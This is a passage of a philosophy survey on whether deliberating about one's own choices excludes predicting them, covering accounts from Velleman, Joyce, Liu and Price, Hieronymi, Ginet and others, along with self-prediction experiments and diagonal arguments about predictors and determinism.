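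Fernandes adapts another example of Langton's. Carlo has learned that he gets whatever present he expects from Santa, within reason. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Once Carlo expected a toy bear, he would have good evidence that he would get one, but until then he has no more reason to expect a bear than a train. Learning about his mother's role doesn't change this. Fernandes concludes that Velleman and Joyce confuse a belief that would be justified once formed with one that a person is justified in forming.

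I think Antill has the best answer to this on Velleman and Joyce's side.

 

He agrees that the diner can't settle on a belief just because it would come true, since the rival belief would too. But he distinguishes reasons that show it would be good to *have* a belief from reasons that show it would be good if the belief were *true*, which he calls optimistic reasons. Optimistic reasons are worthless as evidence about tomorrow's weather, but a person can use them to work out what will happen in matters under her control, by deciding what is to happen. The diner's reason for believing that she will order white is that white is better.

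Antill's answer also fits the case of an insomniac in the MIT notes, who believes that he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief keeps him awake. He doesn't intend to stay awake, but he might if he held the belief because he wanted to stay awake. But the diner's reasons for the belief are now just her reasons for ordering white, so a critic can describe the same events more simply. She decides on white because it is better, and then infers from her decision that she will order it. Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* cites Sarah Paul, who classifies Grice as holding an inferential view of this kind, on which intending to do something involves believing that one will do it but isn't the same as believing it. On the critic's description, the diner's belief rests on evidence from the start and needs no special exemption, but deciding remains something other than believing, which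 Velleman and Joyce had hoped to avoid.

Fernandes also doubts that epistemic freedom explains the feeling of being free. Suppose Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading, and her partner tells her that she will go to bed. She trusts him and believes it, and the belief leads her to go. Her belief is self-fulfilling, and she could know that it is, yet she formed it from testimony, as she might form a belief about anyone. In another of Fernandes's examples, Raamy is so stubborn that he would swim in a crocodile-filled river if he believed that he would. But he is too frightened to form the belief, so he doesn't feel free to swim. To exclude this case, Velleman has to add that the agent must seem able to form the belief, and that apparent ability is close to what he set out to explain.

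Langton also objects to Velleman's mechanism on the grounds that it misdescribes people's motives. A shopper who was asked whether he put butter in his basket in order to know what he was doing would probably say no. If Velleman is right, the shopper is mistaken about his own motives, and so is everyone else who acts on an intention. Joyce avoids this objection because his account doesn't rely on a desire for self-knowledge.

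### Intending without believing

Other philosophers deny that people always believe they will do what they intend. In 1978 Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that he is succeeding. Michael Bratman's example from 1987 is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to become absentminded once he is riding. He neither believes that he will stop nor believes that he won't.

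These examples count against Velleman more than against Joyce. The cyclist can be sure that he has decided to stop, even if he isn't sure that he will stop. Neither case involves an option in Levi and Spohn's sense, since neither man is certain that he will do the thing if he chooses it. The writer's option is to press hard, and he presumably believes he is doing that.

Bratman has also argued that, on Velleman's view, some beliefs would wrongly count as intentions. A person may foresee a side effect of her plan without intending it, even though her belief that it will happen is self-fulfilling and rests partly on her desires. Velleman therefore needs another way to distinguish deciding from expecting.

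### Whether predicting an act changes it

If people's beliefs about their own acts help cause those acts, then asking people to predict their acts might change what they do. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which callers asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. Nearly half predicted that they would. A few days later, another caller made the request, and 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. The predictions were too optimistic, but Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because making the predictions brought people's behaviour much closer to them.

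The effect could also make people less willing to do what they were asked. In another of his experiments, students tended to predict that they would refuse to write an essay against their own views, and they then refused more often than students who hadn't made a prediction. This suggests that the predictions weren't just reminders.

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues applied the idea to voting in 1987. Before the 1984 presidential election, they asked one group of students to predict whether they would vote. Turnout was 86.7% in this group and 61.5% among students they hadn't asked. A 25-percentage-point gain from one question would be extraordinary, but the groups were small. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the test with a much larger sample of voters in 2003 and found no reliable increase in turnout.

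Pooled results suggest that asking people about their intentions or expectations has a small effect on what they do. In 2015, Angela Rodrigues and colleagues found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations in trials on health behaviour. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues found 0.24 across 116 tests, while Sarah Wilding and colleagues found 0.14 across 94 tests, with smaller effects in the better-controlled studies. An effect of 0.14 would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 56%.

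None of these experiments measures *f*(*p*), because the researchers didn't set anyone's credence. They compared people who had answered a question with people who hadn't, and the second group may have had expectations too. Answering can also make a person feel committed to the caller, or bring her own attitudes to mind. And most of the acts were days away, whereas Velleman and Joyce are writing about the belief a person forms in deciding.

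In 2010, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers published a study of more than 287,000 people before a Pennsylvania primary. Asking people to predict whether they would vote had no reliable effect on turnout. When callers also asked what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand, turnout rose by about 4 percentage points among the people they reached. Someone who answers those questions has to decide part of what she will do.

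## The view that choosing replaces evidence about oneself

When a caller asks a voter what time she will go to the polls, the voter usually answers by picking a time. She could consult the evidence about her habits, but people seldom answer questions about their plans that way. Liu and Price think this is the truth behind the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. On their view, a person finds out what she will do by deciding what to do, and while she is choosing, this replaces any inquiry into the evidence about herself.

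### Transparency

If someone asks whether your brother thinks it is raining, you consider what he has said and whether he took an umbrella. If she asks whether you thought so an hour ago, you try to remember. But if she asks whether you think so now, you look out of the window. In 1969 Roy Edgley called this feature of first-person thought "transparency", because you look through the question about your belief to a question about the weather. You may be wrong about the rain, so the two questions can have different correct answers, but you can't answer one without answering the other.

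Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explains transparency by distinguishing two kinds of inquiry. A theoretical inquiry into your mind ends in a description of it, and you could inquire into anyone else's mind in the same way. A deliberative inquiry ends with your forming or endorsing an attitude. At the window, you learn what you believe about the rain by making up your mind about it. Moran thinks nobody could rely on theoretical inquiry alone, because if you treated all your thoughts as evidence about what you believe, you would no longer have any beliefs.

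He extends this to action. When the diner asks herself what she is going to order, she looks at the menu rather than her past orders. Once she settles on white, she knows she will order it. She can then tell her companion, who might have reached the same conclusion by watching her.

Liu and Price go further and conclude that while someone deliberates about a matter, she can't also conduct a theoretical inquiry into her own mind about it. They take the strong thesis, properly understood, to be this claim applied to action. The claim lets them answer two of Hájek's objections that the comparison with Miss Marple didn't fully meet. The person who discovers that the file is about her loses her estimates because she is now the one choosing, and she can't choose while conducting the kind of inquiry that produced them. For the same reason, the diner loses her credence of 0.5 at seven o'clock, even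 though she has no new evidence.

But transparency as Moran describes it doesn't go that far. He says that people normally know what they will do by deciding, but he allows that someone may know it on purely predictive grounds. And even if nobody can treat *all* her thoughts as evidence, she may still treat some of them that way. For example, a juror may know that she nearly always sides with the prosecution. She shouldn't count this as evidence that the defendant is guilty, but while she is still weighing the case, she can expect that she will vote to convict.

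### Ordering toast

Liu and Price illustrate their claim by imagining you as a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the proprietor asks whether you will have toast, and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. Your answer about today commits you, because she can bill you for toast you order and don't eat, but your answer about tomorrow is only a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts she loses patience and sarcastically asks whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order it *today*.

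Liu and Price consider three practical explanations for why that sounds odd. Deciding may leave you no attention for forecasting. Forecasting may be pointless, because you no longer need a forecast once you have ordered. Or your expectation may change so quickly while you decide that any answer would be out of date at once. A digital assistant could get around the first problem by forecasting for you, but its forecast might still be pointless or out of date.

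Liu and Price think that deliberating and predicting your own choice also conflict in kind. If someone asks what you expect to order while you are deciding about toast, they are just asking you again what you will have. More attention or better records wouldn't remove this conflict. The assistant can make a forecast, but the forecast isn't yours, because the assistant doesn't share responsibility for what you decide. Liu and Price compare the assistant to a phone that predicts the ruling of the electronic line judge in a tennis match. The phone isn't part of the umpiring, however accurate it is.

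Yet the two questions do seem to be different. Suppose you can't make up your mind, and the proprietor's old toaster takes five minutes to warm up, so she asks whether it is worth switching on. "Probably," you say, "I usually give in." You have told her what you expect without ordering anything. Liu and Price could reply that you stopped deliberating to answer her. Perhaps you did, but you can still remember your answer when you go back to deciding. The practical explanations are enough to explain both cases. Her sarcastic question is silly because she has no use for the forecast, whereas here she can use it to decide whether to switch on the toaster.

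### How much of the dispute is verbal

Liu and Price don't insist that everyone use "credence", "agent" and "deliberation" as they do. The strong thesis holds in Ramsey's model, where a credence is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that whether we will do something we are considering is not "an intellectual problem", because it is in our power to make it true or false. But as Liu and Price point out, the thesis fails if the agent's credences also include the assistant's forecast, or an estimate that she made at noon and stored. They rule out only a credence that she forms by considering evidence about herself while she deliberates. They allow one that comes from tentative deliberation, so a diner who is leaning towards white may be fairly confident that she will order it.

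This settles only part of the dispute. Hájek would still disagree with Liu and Price about what the diner should think, even if they agreed on what to call it. Hájek thinks that if she learns while choosing that there is a 70% chance she will order red, her credence that she will order it should be 0.7. Liu and Price's view implies that she can't treat the chance as evidence about her order until she stops choosing.

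### Joyce's Evidential Autonomy Thesis

Liu and Price also try to reconcile Levi with Joyce, one of his main opponents. In 2007 Joyce proposed the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, which holds that while an agent who thinks of herself as free is deliberating, her confidence that she will do something "need not" match the strength of her existing evidence for it. Liu and Price say this is in effect the strong thesis. Ramsey holds that she has no belief about her act until she has formed an intention. Joyce holds that she has one earlier, because he counts a forming intention as partly a belief, but that this belief need not match her earlier evidence. On both accounts, making it true that she will do something replaces discovering whether she will.

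They think Joyce needs transparency to explain why his thesis holds. He appeals to the fact that decisions are self-fulfilling beliefs, but that alone doesn't justify ignoring evidence about what one will decide. A coin could have "The result is heads" printed on its heads side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up will be true, but that is no reason to ignore evidence that the coin is biased when predicting the toss.

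Transparency would also explain Joyce's remark that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. If the agent gets her credence in an act from her reasons for it, the credence can't be one of those reasons. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) gives a counterexample. Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own, so his belief that he is likely to do something seems to give him a reason not to do it. Liu and Price partly answer this when they discuss someone who acts to prove his own prediction right. His reason is that he once made the prediction, and he can remember making it without relying on it now. This answer covers Bob if he wants to defy what he predicted an hour ago, but not if he wants to defy what he expects now.

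Liu and Price's reading only partly fits what Joyce wrote. They concede that "need not" is weaker than what they want, since it lets the agent ignore the evidence but doesn't stop her from using it. They also quote his 2002 conclusion that deliberation "mandates" prediction rather than crowding it out. In his 2009 slides, Joyce describes the probabilities of acts during deliberation as "just predictions about future behavior". He also requires the agent to take account of evidence about what she is likely to do whenever it bears on what her acts would cause.

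His treatment of the Murder Lesion case is even harder to reconcile with their reading. The method he prefers requires your credence that you will shoot to stay between the 10% rate for people without the lesion and the 70% rate for people with it, however much you want to shoot. Those figures wouldn't limit someone who could ignore all the evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce and Levi agree that being likely to do something is not a reason for doing it, but they disagree about whether a person who is choosing needs to predict her own act.

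### Resolving against the odds

Vavova objects that Hájek considers only easy choices, such as which wine to order, and so misses the best version of the view, which Marušić developed for things that are hard to do. The woman who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions faces a puzzle when she considers resolving to train for a marathon. If she believes that she will keep the resolution, she goes against her evidence. If she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can make it sincerely. And if she gives up making resolutions, she has to give up marriage vows and quitting smoking too.

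Because of this puzzle, Vavova gives the 30% a different role when the runner herself is deciding. If the runner bet against herself as a bookmaker would, she would be treating her training as if it weren't up to her.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler try to explain how a runner should use such evidence. Suppose she has an 80% chance of getting a place in a race by lottery and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But she can decide to run if she gets a place, whereas she can't decide to run if she runs. Nor can she decide to run if she still feels like it on the day, because that is only a decision to wait and see. Her plan can allow for an injured ankle, which would give her a reason to drop out, but not for a wish to stay in bed, which wouldn't.

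They conclude that her belief that she will run rests on her reasons for running and doesn't need evidence that she will. Someone who forecasts that a politician will enter an election is trying to match a fact that doesn't depend on the forecaster's reasoning, whereas the runner's reasoning settles whether she runs. She should treat the 20% chance of failure as a sign of difficulty, and perhaps join a training group, but she shouldn't base a forecast on it. If she did, they argue, she would be committed to saying "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which they consider incoherent.

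That sentence does sound wrong, seemingly because it asserts something flatly and then hedges it. "It will rain, though there is a 20% chance that it won't" also sounds wrong, and nobody infers from this that people can't have credences about rain.

Marušić and Schwenkler also give the evidence more weight than their conclusion suggests. They compare the runner to someone who does a long calculation correctly but has evidence that she often makes mistakes. That person doesn't know the answer, and in the same way the 20% prevents the runner from knowing that she will run. If the evidence can do that, it should presumably also affect her confidence. Running the marathon also isn't an option in Levi's sense, since she isn't sure that she will run if she decides to.

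### Certain but undecided

Hieronymi (2026), in *Decision and Prediction*, agrees that predicting and deciding are different but denies that either excludes the other. She imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain and plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your belief won't make you walk. If they want you to walk intentionally, they also have to make you decide to. Evidence bears on whether you *will* walk, and the attractions of a walk bear on whether *to* walk. Some philosophers describe this as a difference between two standpoints, and infer that nobody can decide on something while regarding it as certain, at least from the same standpoint. Hieronymi thinks this inference is mistaken and that it is enough to distinguish the two questions.

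Suppose a woman is deciding whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is certain that she will, and she trusts her friend enough to say, "Yes, I know I will." But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons in the way her friend expects her to. Hieronymi thinks she doesn't need to set the prediction aside as she comes to see them. If anything, she will grow more confident in it, because her friend evidently knows her well.

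This also helps with Vavova's puzzle, because Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may be uncertain whether she will fall ill, even though nothing she does will make a difference. The woman is certain that she will adopt, even though it depends on her decision, because she is certain what she will decide. The runner can also accept the 30% figure without treating her training as out of her hands. For Hieronymi, the runner's problem is that she expects to do something other than what she thinks she should. Marušić and Schwenkler say that people evade responsibility when they try to predict what is up to them. Hieronymi replies that some people who plan around a prediction of their own weakness are taking responsibility for it.

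A defender of the weak thesis could say that the woman isn't deciding whether to adopt, but only looking for reasons for a conclusion she already accepts, like a student looking for the proof of a theorem her teacher has told her is true. But the woman won't adopt unless she decides to, whereas the theorem is true whether or not the student finds a proof. If Hieronymi is right about this case, even the weak thesis is false.

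### A defence or a retreat

In Vavova's example, the runner keeps her credence and only its role changes, so Vavova isn't defending Levi's strong thesis. Liu and Price defend it only for credences that the agent forms from evidence about herself while deliberating. Their claim is weaker than the strong thesis but close to Levi's position in 2007, when he allowed such credences as long as the agent doesn't use them to calculate expected utilities. He accepted that some measures of belief have other functions, but thought probabilities were useless unless they could be used in that calculation.

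Hájek's side can answer that a credence is still a credence even if it no longer guides one particular choice. Your "probably" plays no part in whether you order toast, but it is a good reason to have the toaster switched on. A follower of Ramsey could object that a warm toaster makes toast a little more attractive, so your answer resembles a bet on your own order. That would make it a poor way to measure your credence exactly, but you would hardly say "probably" if you had no opinion. You also acted on the belief by having the toaster switched on, and Ramsey took a credence to be the extent to which we are prepared to act on a belief.

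## Whether a decision can be known before it is made

The woman in Hieronymi's example is certain that she will adopt a child but hasn't decided to. Several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s thought that nobody could be in this position. Their claim resembles the weak thesis, but it is about knowledge rather than certainty. Carl Ginet used it to argue that decisions have no causes.

### Ginet's argument

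Ginet published the argument in 1962. With its assumptions written out, it goes like this:

1. Someone who decides what to do settles a question that was open for her until then.
2. If she already knows what she will do, either she has already decided or she believes that it isn't up to her.
3. In both cases she has nothing left to decide.
4. So nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it.
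5. If decisions had causes, a person could in principle learn the causes of her decision and work out in advance what it would be.
6. So decisions don't have causes.

Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart anticipated step 2 in 1958. They held that if you are certain what you will do because of your reasons for doing it, you have already decided, whereas if you are certain because of evidence about yourself, you imply that the act won't be fully voluntary. Oldenquist's *Self-Prediction* (1967) attributes the dilemma in step 2 to Hampshire and David Pears as well as to Ginet.

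Step 5 is doubtful. As A. J. Stenner objected in 1964, an event can be predictable in principle without being predictable by everyone in all circumstances. The diner's companion might work out her order from its causes even if she can't.

Oldenquist points out that another argument from the same years contradicts step 5. Suppose the diner discovers causes that would lead her to order white. The discovery might change her order, so she has to check whether it will. The result of that check might change her order too, so she has to check again, and so on without end. On this argument, her decision could have causes and she still couldn't predict it from them. But she may not need to check each thought separately. Most people know that no thought about their own forecasts would lead them to drink petrol. The diner might similarly know that no thought about her forecast would change her order,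 and this would cover the thought she is having now.

### Knowing without having decided

Suppose the diner is certain that she would refuse a shot of petrol if the waiter brought one. She has never considered the matter, so she hasn't decided to refuse. She also doesn't think refusing is outside her control, since she could pick up the glass and drink. Step 2 therefore seems false.

Ginet's better reply is that she will never make a decision about the petrol, because she will just wave it away. The example would then refute step 2 but not step 4. He could instead say that she has a standing intention not to poison herself, and that this counts as having decided. But if a settled disposition counts as a decision, anyone with predictable tastes has already decided nearly everything, and step 2 becomes true by definition.

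A counterexample to step 4 needs someone who knows what she will decide and later really does decide it. In *Can God Make up His Mind?*, Kapitan (1984) discusses a case from Philip Quinn. Smith knows that if White invites him to a concert tomorrow, he will decide to go. He then learns that White will invite him, and infers that he will decide to go. Kapitan replies that Smith knows this only because he already intends to go if invited. Tomorrow he will merely "rehearse" a decision he has already formed, like someone who decides at night to go swimming at nine and thinks of it again when he wakes up.

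This reply is less convincing when the forecast comes from someone else. Hieronymi's woman believes her friend before she has made a decision, so she has no decision to rehearse. Kapitan might suspect that she has privately made up her mind. He suspects the same of a man who hates winter sports but knows that he will decide to go skiing next winter, because his fiancée loves skiing and his tastes will come to match hers.

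Hieronymi gives another case that rules out this suspicion. You pay neuroscientists to make sure you decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One morning it is cold, and at seven you decide to stay on the couch. You are still confident that they will change your mind, and at 7:30 they do. Until then you hadn't decided to walk, because your latest decision was to stay in.

Ginet could say that with a chip in your brain, you no longer think the walk is up to you, but that isn't plausible for the woman, whose friend just knows her well. He could also say that she has only a good guess. But if knowledge requires that much certainty, people know very little about the future, including what their friends will do. By ordinary standards, step 4 looks false. Kapitan himself doubts it and relies instead on the weaker claim that someone deliberating believes, as the woman does, that she hasn't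 yet decided.

In 1968 Alvin Goldman imagined finding a library book that describes his whole life. He tries to refute it by looking up what he will be doing in eighteen minutes, and finds the entry "He is reading this sentence." He shuts the book, determined not to read the entry at that time. Later he opens it at an earlier page, loses track of the time, and comes across the sentence again at the predicted minute.

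The story is consistent, so a person can read a true forecast of his own act, try to falsify it and fail. But it doesn't test step 4, because he reads the sentence by accident rather than by decision. A better test would be an entry like "He decides to order white", read by someone who trusts the book. An author who knew how his reader would react could include any such entry that would still come true after the reader saw it. Such an entry would be a fixed point, like the accurate self-forecasts discussed earlier. The reader would then be in the same position as the woman with the reliable friend.

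People can also decide without knowing what they will do, like Bratman's absentminded cyclist. Oldenquist therefore thinks it is a mistake to suppose that a decision gives a person new knowledge about the future. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, suggests that if someone already knows how their deliberation will end, we should look for their decision in the past. That is usually good advice, but the woman is an exception.

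### MacKay on forecasts that don't bind

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that a choice could be free in one sense even if the brain were a perfectly predictable mechanism. Suppose a scientist scans the diner's brain and calculates that she will order white. If she hears this and believes it, her new belief changes the state of her brain. The calculation may no longer hold, because it was about her brain without that belief.

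A scientist who predicts a woman's choice from the state of her brain could allow for the effect of telling her by looking for a forecast that will be correct if she believes it. But that forecast describes a brain that contains the belief, so she makes no mistake if she rejects it. MacKay concluded that she is not unconditionally bound to accept any forecast before she chooses, and called this "logical indeterminacy". The scientist can still be right if he keeps his forecast to himself, and she will agree afterwards that he was.

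The argument works best for a forecast of her whole brain state, because that state must differ depending on whether she believes the forecast. A forecast of her order contains far less detail. If she would order white whether she believed the forecast, rejected it or never heard it, then a forecast that she will order white is true, and she would be wrong to reject it. Whether a person would be wrong to reject a forecast therefore depends on how much hearing it affects her choice.

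### Contrarians

Some choosers do the opposite of whatever anyone tells them they will do. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a simple box that behaves this way. If someone enters a prediction of which light it will flash, red or green, it flashes the other.

Nobody can enter a correct prediction into this box. But an onlooker who sees someone enter "green" can predict red, as long as he keeps it to himself. Even the person who enters "green" can know that the red light will flash. Oldenquist, who discusses a similar machine, compares that person to someone who tells a man he will decide one thing because she knows that hearing it will make him decide the other.

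Takács concludes from this kind of paradox that determinism contradicts itself. But Ismael's box is deterministic. The box only rules out a predictor that is always right even when it must reveal its predictions, and Ismael argues that determinism never implied that the world could contain one.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argues that a person can sometimes defeat a prediction even when it is kept secret from her. Suppose the diner wants to prove her companion wrong, knows all the information he is using, and has time to work out what follows from it. If that information implied that she would order white, she would realise this and order red. So it implies either a false forecast or none. Scriven contrasts this with the case of an ordinary contrarian, whom an observer can predict in secret. The companion can't make a sound prediction even in secret,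 unless he has information that the diner doesn't know he has.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected in 1966 that Scriven can't give both the diner and her companion enough time to finish their calculations. To predict her order, the companion has to work out the result of her calculation, which includes working out the result of his, so each can finish only after the other has.

### Programs that predict themselves

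The same problem arises for a program that has to finish a complete simulation of itself before it answers. The simulated program also has to finish a simulation of itself, and so on. Suppose the whole run takes *T* steps. The simulation takes at least *T* steps and giving the answer takes at least one more, so

*T* ≥ *T* + 1

No finite number satisfies this, so the program never produces an answer. It could avoid the problem with a shortcut. For example, if its last line makes it print "white" whatever happens before, it only has to check that line.

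No predictor works for every program. Suppose someone claims to have one that correctly reports, from any program's code, whether the program will print "white" or "red". We can then write a program called Contrary, which gives its own code to the predictor, waits for the report, and prints the other colour. Any report the predictor gives about Contrary will be wrong, and if it never gives one, Contrary never prints anything. Either way, the predictor fails for Contrary. This kind of argument, called a diagonal argument, also shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

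A second predictor could correctly predict "red" for Contrary by running the first predictor and getting "white". But we could write another program that consults the second predictor and does the opposite. Every predictor therefore fails on some program, but some other predictor can predict that program correctly. Scriven compares his result to Gödel's theorem, which implies that when a system of arithmetic is strengthened, there is always some new formula it can't prove.

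In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell draws a weaker conclusion than Levi's. Askell argues that if an agent is free to choose, nobody can *always* predict what she will do, even with full information about her and even if she doesn't choose at random. This is compatible with people predicting their own choices much of the time, but unlike Levi's thesis, it also covers predictions by others.

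Askell's example is Bob, a rebel who enjoys defying predictions. A machine predicts him with 99% accuracy when he can't see its output. But if he sees that it gives an act a probability of 50% or more, he won't do it, and if he sees a lower figure, he will. Three assumptions conflict: that some process accurately predicts every process, that Bob always defies the prediction he sees, and that someone can show him the prediction. Computer scientists give up the first in response to the halting problem. The second is harder to give up, though if Bob were predicting himself, he might be unable to avoid an accurate forecast between forming his intention and acting on it. Giving up the third would mean supposing that the machine breaks down every time someone tries the experiment.

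Askell thinks this limit shouldn't worry us much, because it isn't surprising that a prediction can fail when it affects what it predicts. That seems right, but it means that deliberation isn't what limits prediction, since Ismael's box doesn't deliberate and nobody can show it a correct forecast either.

### Beings that know everything

If nobody can know a decision in advance, an omniscient being can't make one. Richard La Croix made this argument about God, and Kapitan defends it. Quinn suggested that God might have made every decision at the first moment of time, leaving no earlier moment at which to know them. Kapitan replies that to decide on something, you have to regard it as not yet settled by anything you know, and an omniscient being can't do that even at the first moment.

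Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, uses a similar argument against Michael Smith's theory that you have most reason to do whatever you would do, or advise yourself to do, if you were perfectly rational and knew everything. Baker thinks no such being could deliberate, because it would already be certain of all its acts from sources other than deliberation, such as brain scans or the laws of psychology. Knowledge that comes from deliberating doesn't create this problem.

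David Hunt argued against Kapitan that knowing you will do something doesn't make it inevitable. Baker answers that an omniscient being can't change this kind of certainty by deciding, because the certainty doesn't come from the being's decisions. And if the being is perfectly rational, it can't decide against what it is certain it will do. The alternatives are therefore out of its power.

Baker's argument may prove too much. A perfectly rational diner who sees that she has most reason to order white can't decide on red either, in the same sense of "can't", but she can still choose white. The argument excludes only decisions against the forecast. An omniscient diner could accept that she will order white and still order it for the reasons in its favour, just as the woman in Hieronymi's example decides to adopt. She might not need to deliberate, but that could be because she already knows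 everything about the wines, which would make deliberation unnecessary even if she knew nothing about her own future acts.

### Choosing after hearing the oracle

People with a single piece of reliable news about the future are in a less extreme position. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge of a future event that is caused by that event. Suppose you can have $1 or $100, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says you should take the $100. If you do take the $1, you may have known that you would, but it wasn't inevitable. You could have thought about the choice, formed the intention to take the $100, and gradually lost confidence in the oracle as you saw yourself reaching for the $100.

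Gallow compares this to staying in bed when you have an important meeting. You may know that you will miss the meeting, but only because you know that you won't get up, so this knowledge doesn't justify staying in bed. Deliberating rationally can destroy such knowledge. Deliberation can crowd out prediction in this way, but it does so by giving you new evidence, and it leaves you with a different credence instead of none. If the oracle had said that you would take the $100, your deliberation would only have confirmed the prediction.

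Foreknowledge of an outcome can be harder to use. In a case Gallow takes from earlier authors, a pauper has to go into battle tomorrow. She has a 90% chance of surviving if she spends her savings on armour and a 10% chance if she doesn't. Survival is worth 10 to her and her savings are worth 1. An oracle tells her that she will survive, but not whether she will buy the armour.

It is tempting to say that she should keep her money, since she will survive anyway. Gallow replies that she doesn't know she would survive *whatever she did*. If she is going to buy the armour, it is probably what will save her, and going without it would be worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If she isn't going to buy it, she will survive with her savings, which is worth 11, and buying it would expose her to a 10% risk of death. With *c* as her credence that she will buy the armour, Gallow's version of causal decision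 theory gives

- Buy: 10*c* + 9(1 − *c*) = 9 + *c*
- Don't buy: 2*c* + 11(1 − *c*) = 11 − 9*c*

Buying is better if *c* is above 0.2, and not buying is better if it is below. Gallow thinks a theory's advice shouldn't depend on the agent's predictions in this way, but points out that causal decision theory has the same problem in Death in Damascus, where nobody sees the future. A pauper who follows the theory can't tell whether to buy armour unless she has some idea of how likely she is to buy it, even after the oracle has told her how the battle will end for her.

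## Whether a believer in determinism can deliberate

A determinist thinks that the laws of nature and the state of the world long ago settle everything that happens. She therefore believes there is already a fact about what she will choose, though she doesn't know what it is. If she is right, only one of her options is compatible with the past and the laws. Several philosophers have concluded that she can't deliberate without contradicting herself.

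### The room with two doors

Peter van Inwagen gave a well-known version of this argument in 1983. He held that someone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by her behaviour that she believes she can do either. She may be wrong, like the man in van Inwagen's *Metaphysics* (2009) who deliberates about whether to leave a room without knowing that it is locked. In a contrasting case, van Inwagen asks the reader to imagine deliberating about which of two doors to leave a room by, while believing that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but having no idea which is which.

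Deliberating about which door to open does seem impossible. Dana Nelkin agrees, but remarks that you could deliberate about which handle to jiggle. Cohen's *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation* discusses a similar case from Richard Taylor. A soldier knows that today's orders about carrying arms are posted and enforced, but not what they are, so he can't deliberate about whether to arm himself.

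A determinist seems to be in this position whenever she has a choice, because she thinks that only one of her options is open and doesn't know which. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, replies that he believes in determinism and deliberated that morning about what to wear. This shows that a person can do both, which van Inwagen doesn't deny. He thinks that such a person has inconsistent beliefs.

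### What a deliberator has to believe

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, points out that a determinist believes that *whatever* she does is already determined. She needn't believe of any particular act that it is determined, just as someone can be sure that one lottery ticket will win without having picked out the winner. On Kapitan's account, an agent takes an act to be open to her if and only if she presumes two things:

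- She would do it if and only if she chose to.
- Her own beliefs leave it open. Whichever of them she considers, it doesn't follow that she will do the act or that she won't.

The second condition implies that she presumes she doesn't yet believe either that she will do it or that she won't. Kapitan says "presumes" because people forget. In his example, Mr Hawkins decides at ten to take his son bowling at three, then forgets. Just before his secretary reminds him, he is wondering whether to play golf instead.

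Derk Pereboom's conditions, from 2014, are similar:

- **Openness:** the agent isn't certain of any option that she will take it, or that she won't. Taking it must also be consistent with everything she treats as settled, or at least she must not believe that it is inconsistent.
- **Efficacy:** for each option, she believes that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would take it on the basis of that deliberation.

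Under Nelkin's 2011 condition, a rational deliberator must believe that she has several alternatives and that her deliberation is the "explanatory nexus" among them, meaning that it explains why she does one thing rather than another.

In the room with two doors, you satisfy the openness condition, because you aren't certain which door you will leave by. But you don't satisfy the efficacy condition. You believe that one of the doors would stay shut even if you judged it best, so your deliberation wouldn't explain why you left by the other. A determinist ordering wine, however, believes that she would order red if she judged red best, and white if she judged white best. Both can be true even if the past and the laws of nature ensure that she will judge white best, because these causes produce her order through her decision.

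The openness condition is close to the weak thesis, and a believer in determinism can satisfy it. The diner may think that the objective chance of her ordering red is already either 0 or 1. If she is 70% confident that it is 1, her credence that she will order red is 0.7.

It is less clear that deliberation requires openness at all. Kapitan supports his version of the openness condition with the example of Nadia, who enters an ice cream shop knowing that chocolate gives her a rash. She believes she would eat chocolate if she chose it, but also that her dislike of it will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't consider it. But she may ignore chocolate simply because she has already compared it with the other flavours and rejected it. The woman in Hieronymi's example is certain that she will adopt a child, which violates the openness condition, but she still seems to be deliberating.

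Kapitan also imagines that an astrologer convinces Nadia that there is one of the 32 remaining flavours she is determined not to choose, without telling her which. On van Inwagen's view, she can no longer deliberate about what to order. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, since Nadia is hungry, has definite tastes, and will choose well only if she thinks about it.

Cohen's own counterexample is harder. Betty can press one button to receive $1,000 or another to send the money to Oxfam. She believes that someone will manipulate her and that the manipulation will determine which button she presses. Cohen argues that she satisfies the conditions of Kapitan, Nelkin and Pereboom but can't rationally deliberate. Caruso thinks she can, which seems right if the manipulation affects how she weighs her debts against other people's poverty, because her weighing still settles who gets the money. If the manipulation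 would move her finger whatever she concluded, she is in the same position as the soldier, and the efficacy condition explains why she can't deliberate.

### A deterministic program that chooses

Consider a short program, with no random element, that orders wine for the diner:

1. List the options, red and white.
2. For each option, calculate how much the diner would enjoy the evening if the program ordered it.
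3. Order the option with the highest score.

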